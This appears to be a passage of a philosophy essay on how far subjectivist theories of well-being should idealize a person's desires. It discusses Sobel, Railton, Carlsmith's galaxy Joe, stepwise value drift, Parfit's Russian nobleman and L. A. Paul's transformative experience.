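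This affects how far the idealization should go. If its purpose is to give someone an accurate view of an option, she needs to know only what bears on that option. The man with the bottle may learn this from one sniff. For the labourer, becoming a mathematician includes understanding proofs, and he may need years of training to see accurately what that is like. Sobel's rationale therefore requires the most idealization when the option is most foreign to the person, which is also when the advisor is most likely to be a stranger.

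Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* continues the argument against Sobel. He still objects that philosophers who reduce normative facts to our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all.

### Whether actual desires avoid alienation

Enoch thinks subjectivists need a special reason to idealize because the motives for subjectivism favour actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Williams wanted people's reasons to be able to explain what they do. Enoch argues that both ideas concern people as they are. He suspects that no subjectivist would idealize if a theory based on actual desires gave the right verdicts.

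Sobel replies that Railton and Williams themselves preferred informed desires, and that they had not misunderstood their own motives. He says it would be weird for a visitor to a strange town to refuse to ask the locals where to eat because the desires she would form on hearing their answer seemed threateningly alien. Most people don't feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. But people do feel alienated from some desires they already have, as when a smoker wishes his craving would go away. A theory that gave authority to every actual desire would have to give authority to the craving too.

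This is a good argument against treating actual desires as the default. It is weaker as a defence of Railton's advisor, because it depends on how people typically feel about small amounts of information. The locals know about restaurants, and listening to them doesn't turn the visitor into somebody else. The prejudiced man in Shemmer's example, who would conclude that his informed self had gone mad, is not typical in this respect, but a theory of his good still has to apply to him.

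### Doing without idealization

A subjectivist who sticks to actual desires doesn't have to count them all. Donald Hubin counts only intrinsic desires, together with whatever would in fact satisfy them. The man with the bottle has an intrinsic desire for something like a pleasant drink, and petrol won't satisfy it. If someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically. Sobel thinks this makes the appeal to actual desires much more palatable. But Enoch asks Hubin, as he asks the idealizers, why some desires should count and others not.

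In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Chris Heathwood distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, as Quinn's radio man wants to turn on radios, from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that only genuine attraction is relevant to well-being. This excludes the radio man's urge without appealing to what he would want if he were better informed.

The pineapple looks harder to accommodate because the person has no actual desire for it. But if he eats it, he will like the taste. A subjectivist can say that this liking makes the experience good for him and gives him reason to try pineapple. We have to imagine his future, but not an improved version of him. Replies like this give some support to Eden Lin, who argues in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2018) that subjectivists don't need to idealize, despite criticizing subjectivism itself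 in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*.

People who have learned to want very little present a more serious problem. Suppose Lena's husband has always controlled their money, and she has stopped wanting a say in how they spend it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person has adjusted to restricted or oppressive circumstances. Many subjectivists would ask what Lena would want if she were autonomous and informed. Stéphane Lemaire, in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), argues that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions to erase or replace such attitudes. He also wants subjectivism to avoid implicit paternalism. If we replace Lena's preference with the preference of a woman who has been autonomous all her life, we may be telling Lena what we would want in her place.

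On a theory that takes her preference as it is, much can still be wrong with her situation. She may want to visit her sister but have no money for the train. She might also enjoy having a say once she had one, just as the other person would enjoy pineapple. But if she has no frustrated desires and would be equally content either way, the theory gives no grounds for saying that she is missing anything. Some readers will think this respects her, and others will think it lets the husband escape blame.

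### Idealizing a little

Limited idealization is an attempt to criticize Lena's preference from within her own outlook. Valerie Tiberius, who defends a value-fulfilment theory, holds that a person's well-being consists in fulfilling values that suit her and that she can pursue together over time. These values involve her emotions and judgements as well as her desires. Suppose Lena is determined that her daughters should learn to handle money, and feels ashamed whenever she asks for a bus fare. Accepting the arrangement then conflicts with both her convictions and her feelings. She could discover this herself, and if she came to want a say, she would be acting on something she already cared about.

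Economists discuss a related procedure called preference purification, working out what people would prefer if they made no reasoning errors. Some critics object that it assumes an inner rational agent, for which there is no psychological evidence. Lukas Beck (2023), in another abstract on PhilArchive, replies that structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, can explain the idea without such an agent. On this approach, we would point out to Lena that her attitudes conflict rather than consult a second Lena.

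In the abstract of a talk on the theme of his *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism*, Dorsey argues that the heart of subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Since he formulated the resonance constraint, he might have been expected to want less idealization than Railton, or none. In his view, critics and defenders have both overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a theory. Sobel, for example, uses it to show a person what an option is like. Someone else might use it to find out what a person values when her attitudes are confused or incomplete. Enoch's watch example counts against improving desires so that they match an independent standard. It has less force against clarifying what a person's attitudes are, since even if the watch determined the time, we would still have to read it properly.

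Coherence matters in judgement subjectivism, the theory that something is good for a person if and only if, and because, she would believe it good for her under the proper conditions. Dorsey has defended a view of this kind. Anthony Kelley objected in 2021 that welfare nihilists believe nothing is good for anyone, yet can surely still benefit from things. Making a nihilist's beliefs coherent may only make her a more thorough nihilist. More generally, an idealization that requires only coherence will do little to help a person whose attitudes are mistaken but coherent. If Lena sincerely thinks that wives should leave money to their husbands, and has brought up her daughters to agree, a limited idealization may leave her preference unchanged.

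### Idealizing fully

On Railton's theory, even this more settled Lena can be mistaken about her good, however contented she is and however well her attitudes fit together. Lena-Plus knows what it would be like for Lena to spend her own wages, and if Lena-Plus wants her to want that, Lena has been mistaken. We could not draw this conclusion from Lena's actual desires or from a tidier version of them. But Lena may think Lena-Plus no longer understands her marriage, and her present outlook may give her no reason to think otherwise.

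Of the ambitious theorists whom Murphy compares, only Railton asks what the informed person would want herself to want. This step protects his theory from the conditional fallacy, but it too needs a justification. According to Sobel, Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that Humean theories of practical reason have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires (desires about desires) rather than to whichever desire is stronger.

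An omniscient advisor may be unable to deliberate. Derek Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* (2015) that, with some provisos, nobody can both predict her own future action and rationally deliberate about whether to perform it. An omniscient agent could always make the prediction, so it could never rationally deliberate about what to do. If he is right, theories that explain reasons by the choices of a perfectly rational, omniscient agent fail. Railton's theory partly escapes this objection, because A+ forms a wish about A rather than choosing an action of his own. But A+ imagines himself about to step into A's place, and if he already knew everything he would do there, it is not obvious that he could treat the question of what to do as open.

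The table compares these positions by how they would treat the mistakes and the people described above.

| How much idealization | What counts | Mistakes it can correct | Alienation it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Heathwood, Lemaire) | The person's actual attitudes, or a subset of them | Mistakes about means, and failures to foresee what she will like | Little from an outside advisor, but she may disown some of the desires that count |
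| Limited, for fit (Tiberius) | Values that suit her and that she can pursue together | Conflicts among her values, and between her values and her feelings | Some, if making her values fit means giving up one that she prizes |
| Limited, for coherence (Dorsey's judgement subjectivism) | What she would believe good for her under the proper conditions | Contradictions and gaps in her outlook | A conclusion may follow from her beliefs and still leave her cold |
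| Full (Railton) | What her fully informed self would want her to want | Ignorance of any option, including ones she has never imagined | The advice may leave her cold, make no sense to her, or come from values that are not hers |

We would need a clear account of what makes something suit a person to say which of these is the right amount of idealization, and Peter Königs (2022) argues that subjectivists have no satisfactory one. He calls this the No-Beating-Heart Challenge, because philosophers have described the idea that a person's good must fit her as the beating heart of subjectivism. If he is right, subjectivists can't use that idea to decide whether Lena-Plus is too idealized. Lena might then have to decide for herself how much authority to give Lena-Plus, a possibility that Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* allows for.

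## When changed values still belong to the person

Lena can at least understand what Lena-Plus wants for her, since she knows other wives who spend their own wages. The main example in Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) is much more remote. Carlsmith doubts that anything like an ordinary human could have full information, so he imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself who developed from the actual Joe and has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something that Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, though he says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether any of it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

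Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands. Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but he would also endorse the results of a process that made him love bricks. Carlsmith therefore asks whether galaxy Joe has noticed something Joe can't see that is precious by Joe's own standards, or has become an alien who merely started out as Joe.

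This is a failure of recognition, because Joe can't see the appeal of the light patterns. He could still take galaxy Joe's word for it, as the labourer might take a mathematician's word that a theorem is beautiful. But that would be odd if the process had replaced his values with somebody else's. So whether he should trust galaxy Joe depends on whether galaxy Joe's values are still Joe's own, and philosophers have proposed several ways to tell.

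### The novel that makes egoists

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or outright errors of logic. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would have this effect on her too. She now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it offered a more compelling vision of life. Reading it won't help her decide between these views, because she already knows which one she would hold afterwards.

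He gives a similar example about pleasure. People who spend time in bliss-inducing machines come to think that nothing else is as good, because the machines stimulate their brains in the same way as travel or romantic love, but more strongly. Someone who now cares about things besides pleasure could describe the change as an addiction, or as finding out how good the experience is.

One proposed test, which Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman, is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince a crowd of anything, the fact that he convinced them of a particular claim is little reason to accept it. The same goes for a pattern of pixels that could implant any belief in a viewer. But the test is too strict, because people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few conclude that the attachment isn't really theirs. It is also too lenient,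 because the novel may work only because of its message about egoism, and a different message in the same style might have no effect.

If the orator persuades people that two plus two is five, we can point out that it isn't. A subjectivist can't object to the novel in the same way, because on that view there is no prior truth about egoism for it to get wrong. We may be tempted to call a change insight when we like the result and manipulation when we don't, and people's judgements about someone's true self seem to show the same tendency.

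### Being continuous with the person

Carlsmith allows that galaxy Joe might not be the same person as Joe, but he thinks a subjectivist could accept this, because what matters may instead be some form of psychological continuity. Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of this relation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two selves are psychologically *connected* when there are direct links between them, as when one remembers what the other did or carries out what the other intended. They are *continuous* when a chain of strongly connected selves joins them. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was eight, but she is continuous with the girl if her self on each day was strongly connected with her self the day before, all the way back to childhood.

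Continuity doesn't explain whether the values a reader acquires from the novel are her own. An altruist who becomes an egoist by reading it keeps her memories, her friends and her plans for the weekend. She is about as continuous with her earlier self as anyone is with who they were the day before. If continuity were enough to make values a person's own, her egoism would be her own even if the book had manipulated her into it.

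Continuity seems no more helpful at the other extreme. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to euthanize a dog called Fido should consult a galaxy-brained being that used to be Fido. We could enlarge Fido's mind gradually enough to make each stage continuous with the last. Even so, it seems strange to let the resulting being decide what the dog really values, and Carlsmith asks what makes humans different. A defender might answer that humans, unlike dogs, already reflect on their values and hope to improve them. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on what a person hopes for as well as on continuity.

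It would be easy to require that idealization preserve the values of Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a fixed place in its machinery. We could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check that the instruction hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need the smarter version to find out what Clippy values, since we could read the instruction. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place in their heads. They have a tangle of desires, habits and convictions, and a subjectivist uses idealization to get a definite set of values from it. She can't also require the process to preserve those values, because on her theory nothing fixes what they are until the process has finished.

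### Approval from the later self

Perhaps the changed self's opinion of the change could decide whether the new values still belong to the person. Galaxy Joe is glad he changed, but someone who was horrified afterward by what a conversion had done to him would have good reason to disown it.

Almost any change in values can lead a person to approve of it afterwards. If a process leaves someone caring only about paperclips, she will be glad of it because it will lead to more paperclips, and she may well describe it as seeing the light. The same applies if she ends up caring only about bricks or only about herself. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", and that the connection to what the person currently cares about becomes tenuous.

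Regret may tell us more than approval does. If a man leaves the bliss machine wishing he could stop wanting to go back, he might himself call that conflict an addiction. But a thorough manipulator would remove the regret too, so we can use regret to detect only less thorough manipulation. People can also regret changes that still belong to them. A woman who learns an unpleasant truth about her family may wish she had never found out, but that hardly shows that her new belief isn't hers.

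### Approval from the present self

Asking the actual person avoids this problem, since no process has yet altered her. The altruist can refuse to count her egoist successor as an improved version of herself, and Joe can decide which ways of enlarging his mind he would trust. Carlsmith finds this approach attractive and in the spirit of subjectivism, but he raises three problems for it.

First, the present self may have no settled view. Someone can be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value. Asking how she would resolve the conflict after proper reflection assumes she knows what proper reflection is. Second, it isn't clear why her attitudes about how to change should overrule her other attitudes. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't have it. Most people would side with the wish, but both are desires, and a subjectivist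 needs some reason to give one authority over the other.

The third problem is more serious, because it undermines the purpose of idealizing. If the person's present view of how she should change is final, she can't be mistaken about it. Someone might prefer to settle all his beliefs at twenty and never hear another argument. Another person might happily agree to look at the pixels. Shemmer's prejudiced man would certainly refuse to accept the self who had lived on the island, and giving his present self a veto would protect his prejudice from the kind of experience that might correct it.

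A natural compromise is to let the present self approve a process without knowing its outcome. The altruist might commit to reading widely, thinking carefully and accepting whatever she then believed. This looks open-minded, and people approach most of their education this way. But if she learns that her reading would make her an egoist, she may reconsider the commitment. Carlsmith thinks this is legitimate, because losing a cherished value can be a reason to distrust the method that would remove it. If so, her approval of the process was only provisional, and we still have to ask what she thinks of the result.

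### How the values came about

Both kinds of approval leave out how the values changed. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) has a well-known example of why this might matter. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else, an outlook she formed through years of her own reflection. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. The next morning Beth finds herself devoted to philosophy, reflects on her new values and wholeheartedly approves of them.

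Ann and Beth now have the same values and give the same reasons for them. If we looked only at how they are now, we would have to say that both own their devotion to philosophy or that neither does. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous with respect to it, because the brainwashers *bypassed* Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. Beth had no opportunity to weigh, resist or shape the new values.

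Mele doesn't object to all bypassing. Roughly, he counts a person as compelled to have an attitude if all of the following are true:

- She acquired the attitude in a way that bypassed her capacities for control.
- As a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it.
- She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
- She has, and had, no other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, apart from any that came about in the same way.

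A smoker who hires a hypnotist to make him dislike cigarettes therefore owns his new dislike, since he arranged it. The last condition also distinguishes the two versions of tactless Nora. If someone secretly made her sympathetic overnight, the Nora who admires her considerate aunt would already have an attitude that supported the change, while the Nora who prides herself on her bluntness might not. It seems right to treat the two differently.

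John Christman's history requirement depends more on how the person regards her past. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether she resisted the development of a desire when she attended to it, or would have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that inhibit it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks whether she would feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected, in a variety of conditions, on how she came to have it. She would be alienated in this sense if she couldn't accept the attitude as part of her life story.

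Both philosophers were trying to explain autonomy, not a person's good. To use their conditions here, we have to assume that values a person didn't acquire autonomously count less toward what is good for her. That is plausible for Beth, whose lost interests still seem to matter to some extent for how her life should go. The conditions also apply only to extrapolation, since a stipulated advisor has no history. Brandt's restrictions on cognitive psychotherapy were already conditions of this kind.

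The novel is harder to classify than the brainwashing. The altruist reads it attentively and can put it down at any time. If her capacities for control include ordinary reading and thinking, the novel doesn't bypass them. But perhaps it works by making generous characters seem slightly ridiculous, so that she loses respect for them without noticing why. We might call this bypassing, but much good fiction influences its readers similarly. We can't say which effects bypass her judgement and which inform it without the distinction between manipulation and insight that the historical condition was meant to supply.

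Christman's conditions depend on who does the reflecting, and when. The altruist would resist if she learned of the novel's effect in advance, but she might not resist while reading, when each chapter seems reasonable. Afterwards she would describe her conversion with pride. The same is true of Shemmer's prejudiced man. He would have refused to go to the island if he had known how it would change him, but he may have stopped resisting as he got to know his companion, and he was later glad of the change. Most readers want to accept his change and reject hers, but it is hard to justify this by a difference in their histories rather than by the fact that respect is better than egoism.

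In the Galaxy Joe case, even if Joe agreed to every operation on his brain and so arranged any bypassing himself, the operations still replaced the capacities he used to control his mental life. His original capacities could not have assessed an argument about the light patterns, so by their standard he had no control over acquiring the new values. His enlarged capacities could assess the argument, but the same operations produced them.

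### Small steps

A comment under *On the limits of idealized values* contains a more promising suggestion. We could take "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next" instead of jumping to galaxy Joe. Joe would approve a slightly better-informed Joe, who would approve another, and so on. The commenter is almost certainly Paul Christiano, since Carlsmith's reply praises a post the commenter wrote in 2012, and Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) is a formal proposal on the same theme.

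This is better than either kind of approval alone. Joe considers only someone very like himself, so he never has to judge a being he can't understand. Approval always comes from the previous self, so no self approves the process that produced it. And a later Joe may still see a mistake that the first Joe would have defended. The prejudiced man, for example, might never agree to become the man from the island, but he might agree to become someone who had talked just once with a gay neighbour.

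The first few steps are also easy to accept. A person who is exhausted and has an hour to make a decision would normally rather leave it to the person she would be after a night's sleep. Christiano makes only modest claims for the idea beyond this point. Once people have dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, they still have to decide which kinds of idealization are best, and finally what to value. He adds that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements, because one person has conflicting desires and different processes may balance them differently. Carlsmith replied that the stepwise version seemed reasonable to defer to, including on how to continue.

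However, steps that a person approves can lead to different sets of values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics. He moves to Delaware with her and reads Seneca. If he had met somebody else, he might have read the egoist novel instead. He could have approved every step in either life, so both sets of values would pass the test.

It is also unclear how thoroughly each step needs checking. Ten copies of Joe could think about a step for a thousand years before allowing it, but a hundred copies thinking for longer might catch an error the ten missed, and those hundred may need checking too. Carlsmith describes a growing army of ethereal Joes who can't move until all their supervisors arrive. In practice we would stop somewhere, which would be fine if we were gathering evidence about Joe's values. It is less satisfactory if the outcome is supposed to define his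 values, because the stopping point then helps determine what they are.

Even with flawless checking, small changes can add up. Suppose we represent a person's values as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each thing she might care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how far they agree, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose each step turns her values by 5 degrees, always in the same direction. Her values before and after each step then have a cosine of 0.996. If her earlier and later selves chose between pairs of options that differed in random ways, few people would withhold approval over the result, because the two selves would disagree only about once in 36 choices (5 degrees is one thirty-sixth of 180).

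After 18 steps of 5 degrees, the arrow has turned 90 degrees, and the cosine between its first and last directions is 0. The first and last selves disagree on half of these choices, as often as if one of them chose by tossing a coin.

| Steps | Angle between first and last self | Cosine | Choices on which they disagree | Average cosine if each turn is in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
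| 1 | 5° | 0.996 | 1 in 36 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 30° | 0.866 | 1 in 6 | 0.977 |
| 12 | 60° | 0.500 | 1 in 3 | 0.955 |
| 18 | 90° | 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.934 |

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured a person's values in degrees. They show that Joe can approve of the second Joe, and the second Joe of the third, even if Joe would not approve of the third. Psychological connection can also fail to carry over from one end of a chain to the other, which is why Parfit needed chains to define continuity.

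The last column gives some grounds for optimism, because random turns mostly cancel out. After 18 steps the average cosine is still 0.934, an angle of about 21 degrees. Serious drift requires a persistent bias, but such a bias is easy to imagine. Suppose each Joe sees a liking for abstract argument as a sign of clear thinking, and so prefers a successor who likes it slightly more than he does. No single choice is unreasonable, but the last Joe may care about little besides abstract argument.

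We could limit drift by comparing each new self with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. If we allowed no more than 30 degrees of difference from the original, the process would stop after six steps in the same direction. But a large change isn't always a bad one. A woman of forty may care about almost entirely different things than she did at ten, and we don't usually say that growing up robbed her of her values. A limit strict enough to stop Joe's drift towards abstraction might also have prevented the changes she went through as she grew up.

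### The nobleman and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who expects his values to change and objects in advance. The man is a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who asks for the land back as only a corrupted later self.

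Suppose that in middle age he does ask. He is continuous with the young man, and he may have changed so gradually that at every stage he would have approved of who he would be a year later. He also approves of his present outlook. His wife may still feel bound by her promise, because she made it to the young man and only the young man could release her. Parfit found this way of talking about earlier and later selves understandable, though in the ordinary sense she has been married to one man throughout.

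It matters why the older man changed his mind. If he has discovered that moneylenders would soon take the land from the peasants, he can appeal to something the young man cared about. The young man should have wanted to hear this, just as the man with the bottle would want to be told about the petrol. If the older man has simply got used to being rich, he has no such appeal to make, and the young man's description of him as corrupted seems fair. The difficult cases lie between these two. The older man may say that years of managing an estate have taught him to value tradition and the duties of a landowner, which he was too young to understand before. But the young man expected him to say something like this and decided in advance not to listen.

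The young man's confidence doesn't prove that he is right. He may be as narrow-minded about landowners as Shemmer's man is about gay people. But his wife can't dismiss him merely because his successor has had more experience, since that experience may have corrupted the successor.

### Deferring as a choice

Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about whether galaxy Joe has gone astray. In his view, the actual Joe has to decide how much authority to give galaxy Joe, who otherwise has none. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the distress rested on a mistake. If the friend would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is just one more fact about him, and he is free to reject both that self and the process that led to it.

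Carlsmith argues in part that even an ideal self can't always defer to an ideal self. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed and asks what she should do, the theory tells her to do whatever she would do in her present situation. But that depends on what she decides, and she is still trying to decide. At some point she has to choose without consulting anyone. (Carlsmith grants that a theory based on desires may avoid this, because desires can arise without a decision.) If the ideal self has to choose this way, it is hard to see why the actual self shouldn't do the same.

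This leaves plenty of room for advice. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. He would be inclined to listen if this ghost told him not to do something, and he trusts it more because he can still understand it. When he imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and founding a civilization of ghosts, he is strongly inclined to defer to them at first. As they become more alien, he becomes less confident, and less sure that there is a correct answer about whether they have gone wrong. He could still decide to adopt their values, but he would be creating an ideal for himself more than discovering one.

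This seems true to how people treat advice, but it gives up much of what full-information accounts were meant to provide. Railton could say that Lonnie was wrong about what was good for him whether or not he chose to listen to Lonnie-Plus. On Carlsmith's view, the prejudiced man can reject his informed self, and unless this conflicts with something else he values, it is hard to say what mistake he has made. Carlsmith does leave some room for mistakes, because a person's plausible idealized selves may agree about some things. If none of them has any interest in eating bricks, he says, devoting one's life to it would be a mistake. But he also says that people may reject their idealized selves even if all of them agree, so it isn't obvious how the agreement could make anyone mistaken.

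Carlsmith admits that he has not worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. He expects it to differ from picking one of two identical tins, since the person isn't indifferent between the options. Another commenter objected that nobody is independent enough of her own values to choose her advisors freely. On this view, the altruist dislikes the egoist's advice because of how she grew up, and she might have welcomed it had her childhood been different. Carlsmith answered that he had not meant to remove this contingency. He thinks that taking responsibility for the decision still differs from supposing that a particular set of advisors already defines the right answer.

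That difference matters most to someone who must act for another person and wants a fixed standard to follow. The young nobleman and the landowner he becomes each choose not to defer to the other. If Carlsmith is right, there may be no further fact about whose values are the man's real ones. His wife could learn everything about how he changed and still have to decide which of them to obey.

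## Choosing an experience that will change one's values

The young nobleman knew roughly what he might turn into, since he had grown up among landowners. Many people face a change in their values knowing less than he did. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a short piece for Oxford University Press, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite will permanently give you new senses and great strength, and you'll look fantastic in everything you wear. You'll also have to sleep in a coffin and live on the blood of farmed animals. All your friends, who used to share your outlook, have already accepted. They say they would never go back but can't explain why to a human.

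Your vampire friends began much like you and have lived as both humans and vampires, so they come fairly close to being informed advisors. But you can't tell whether they have discovered something wonderful or have just become creatures that like being vampires.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* for someone if she can learn what it is like only by having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually epistemically but not personally transformative. Paul thinks becoming a parent is both for most people. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extends the argument to many other choices, including careers.

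### A missing number

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes how people are supposed to decide whether to have a child. They imagine life with a child and life without one, and choose the life they think they would rather live. Decision theory has a tidier version of this. For each act, we list the possible outcomes, give each a probability *p* and a value *v*, and calculate:

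expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + …

A rational person chooses the act with the highest total. Paul accepts rough estimates, since nobody can put exact numbers on a life.

Paul objects that a childless person can't estimate even roughly how good or bad having a child would be for them. She compares this person to Mary the colour scientist, who can't know before she sees red whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Similarly, someone who has never held their own newborn doesn't know which feelings and desires this would produce, or what having them would be like. They can't learn this from looking after a niece, because that experience is too different. They might guess the right value, but only by luck. They can't leave this value out of the decision either, because it might outweigh everything else. So Paul concludes that it isn't rational to choose either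 to have a child or to remain childless based on what you think having one would be like.

Choosing such an experience differs from taking an ordinary risk. You may be certain that a vampire's bite will turn you into a vampire and still have no value for being one to multiply by that probability. Cautious rules don't help much. Under the *maximin* rule, a person chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can follow it by ordering a plain steak, because she knows how unpleasant bad seafood can be. But someone who has never eaten anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad the worst outcome of trying it would be.

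Paul's conclusion still allows people to choose some new experiences rationally. A couple who need more hands on the farm can rationally choose to have children for that reason, and a foreigner can rationally taste Vegemite for a large cash reward, whatever it tastes like. According to *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), her challenge also does not affect a traditional conception of decision theory as a set of consistency conditions on preferences. Someone can consistently prefer a coffin to a bed, but Paul is asking what could justify that preference.

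### Estimating the value anyway

Paul argues that asking people who have had the experience doesn't solve the problem, because a description can't convey it to someone who has had nothing like it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives her example of durian, a fruit that reportedly smells like dead rats. Someone who hears this still doesn't know what durian tastes like or how much she would value it.

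One could instead ignore what parenthood feels like and decide by looking at how parents fare. The studies Paul cites are mixed, but many report lower life satisfaction among parents with children at home. One analysis of survey data found no group of parents with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. If Sally decided this way, she would remain childless, even though she has always thought a child would make her happy. Anne has always expected to be miserable as a mother, but she would have to have a child if the studies had found that parents were happier. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, because what Sally and Anne want plays no part in them. She adds that nobody yet knows which characteristics make a person likely to be happier as a parent, so Sally can't look up how people like her have done.

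Paul may exaggerate how strange it is to defer to statistics, since people sensibly let them overrule their hunches about surgery. But a survey of parents can't settle whose values should count, because it measures the satisfaction of people whose values have already changed. Similarly, you would still hesitate to become a vampire even if all your vampire friends said they were happy with the change.

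A more promising reply is that a person can assign probabilities to a value she doesn't know. Suppose you have eaten other salty spreads and think there is a 30 per cent chance that you would rate Vegemite 5 and a 70 per cent chance of −3. Its expected value is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−3) = −0.6, so if you rate marmalade 1, you should have the marmalade. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) defends similar estimates for parenthood, arguing that a new experience resembles familiar ones closely enough to give us partial knowledge of it. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations are enough to make the ordinary way of deciding rational.

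Paul considers a simple version of this reply, which lists "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes. She objects that you still wouldn't know how intense the pleasure or disgust would be. But you can assign probabilities to the intensity too, and nobody expects tasting Vegemite to be worse than breaking a leg. The range is much wider for parenthood, but most adults have loved somebody and gone without sleep, which gives them some basis for estimating it. The reply is weaker for becoming a vampire, because a vampire's new senses may resemble nothing a human has felt.

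Knowing exactly how much you would enjoy drinking blood as a vampire wouldn't settle whether to become one. You would still find the idea revolting now, even if you knew that the revulsion would pass. Paul asks whether the human's assessment or the vampire's should determine who you become. A fully informed advisor could tell you how much you would enjoy drinking blood, if she could avoid the problems Sobel found with living many lives in series. But she would still have to weigh the two lives by the preferences of a human, a vampire or somebody else.

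### New standards for old decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this problem in her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, some thirty years before Paul's book. She uses "opting" for a choice that the chooser knows will transform the core of their beliefs and desires and can't be reversed. The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in the chooser's life, and they may judge how their life has gone by comparison with it. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

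On the usual account, the rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given her beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls these beliefs and desires the person's *rationality base*, and opting replaces it with another. However carefully someone deliberates, she has to use standards she won't have afterwards, and she can't foresee what the new ones will be like.

In a note to her later essay *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He finally had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. She responds to the question of whether he made the right choice with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

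She advises breaking the big step into small, reversible ones where possible. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. Some choices, such as becoming a vampire, can't be tried first. She distinguishes this approach from *drifting*, which is making a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. (She also distinguishes opting from *converting*, in which a person feels that she has no choice and comes to see her old life as wrong.) A deliberate trial is better than drifting, but it can change the person who has to judge it. After the term abroad, the academic may prefer to stay because of tastes she picked up there.

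Paul suggests that we ask whether we want to discover who we would become, rather than what the new life would be like. Someone can answer this from her present preferences, because she may know that she is curious even if she has no idea what she will find. Paul thinks that choosing on this basis, for the sake of revelation, may be the most rational response to a transformative choice.

Choosing an experience for what it would reveal avoids the missing number, but it has a serious drawback: one can be curious about almost any transformation, including bad ones. The altruist in Carlsmith's example could be curious about what it is like to be an egoist, but that would hardly justify reading the novel. If she wants to rank possible changes by more than how much they would reveal, she again needs some idea of what they would be like. Revelation also seems an odd main reason for having a child,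 who presumably has needs of his own.

### Giving each self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that neither the present self nor the later one should decide alone. He wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. He explains that his current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He therefore treats himself as a "corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values who together make up one person.

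Pettigrew's method combines the probabilities that a person assigns now with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. He rejects three other views: that her utilities don't really change, that she should rely on higher-order utilities, and that one set of utilities is the true one.

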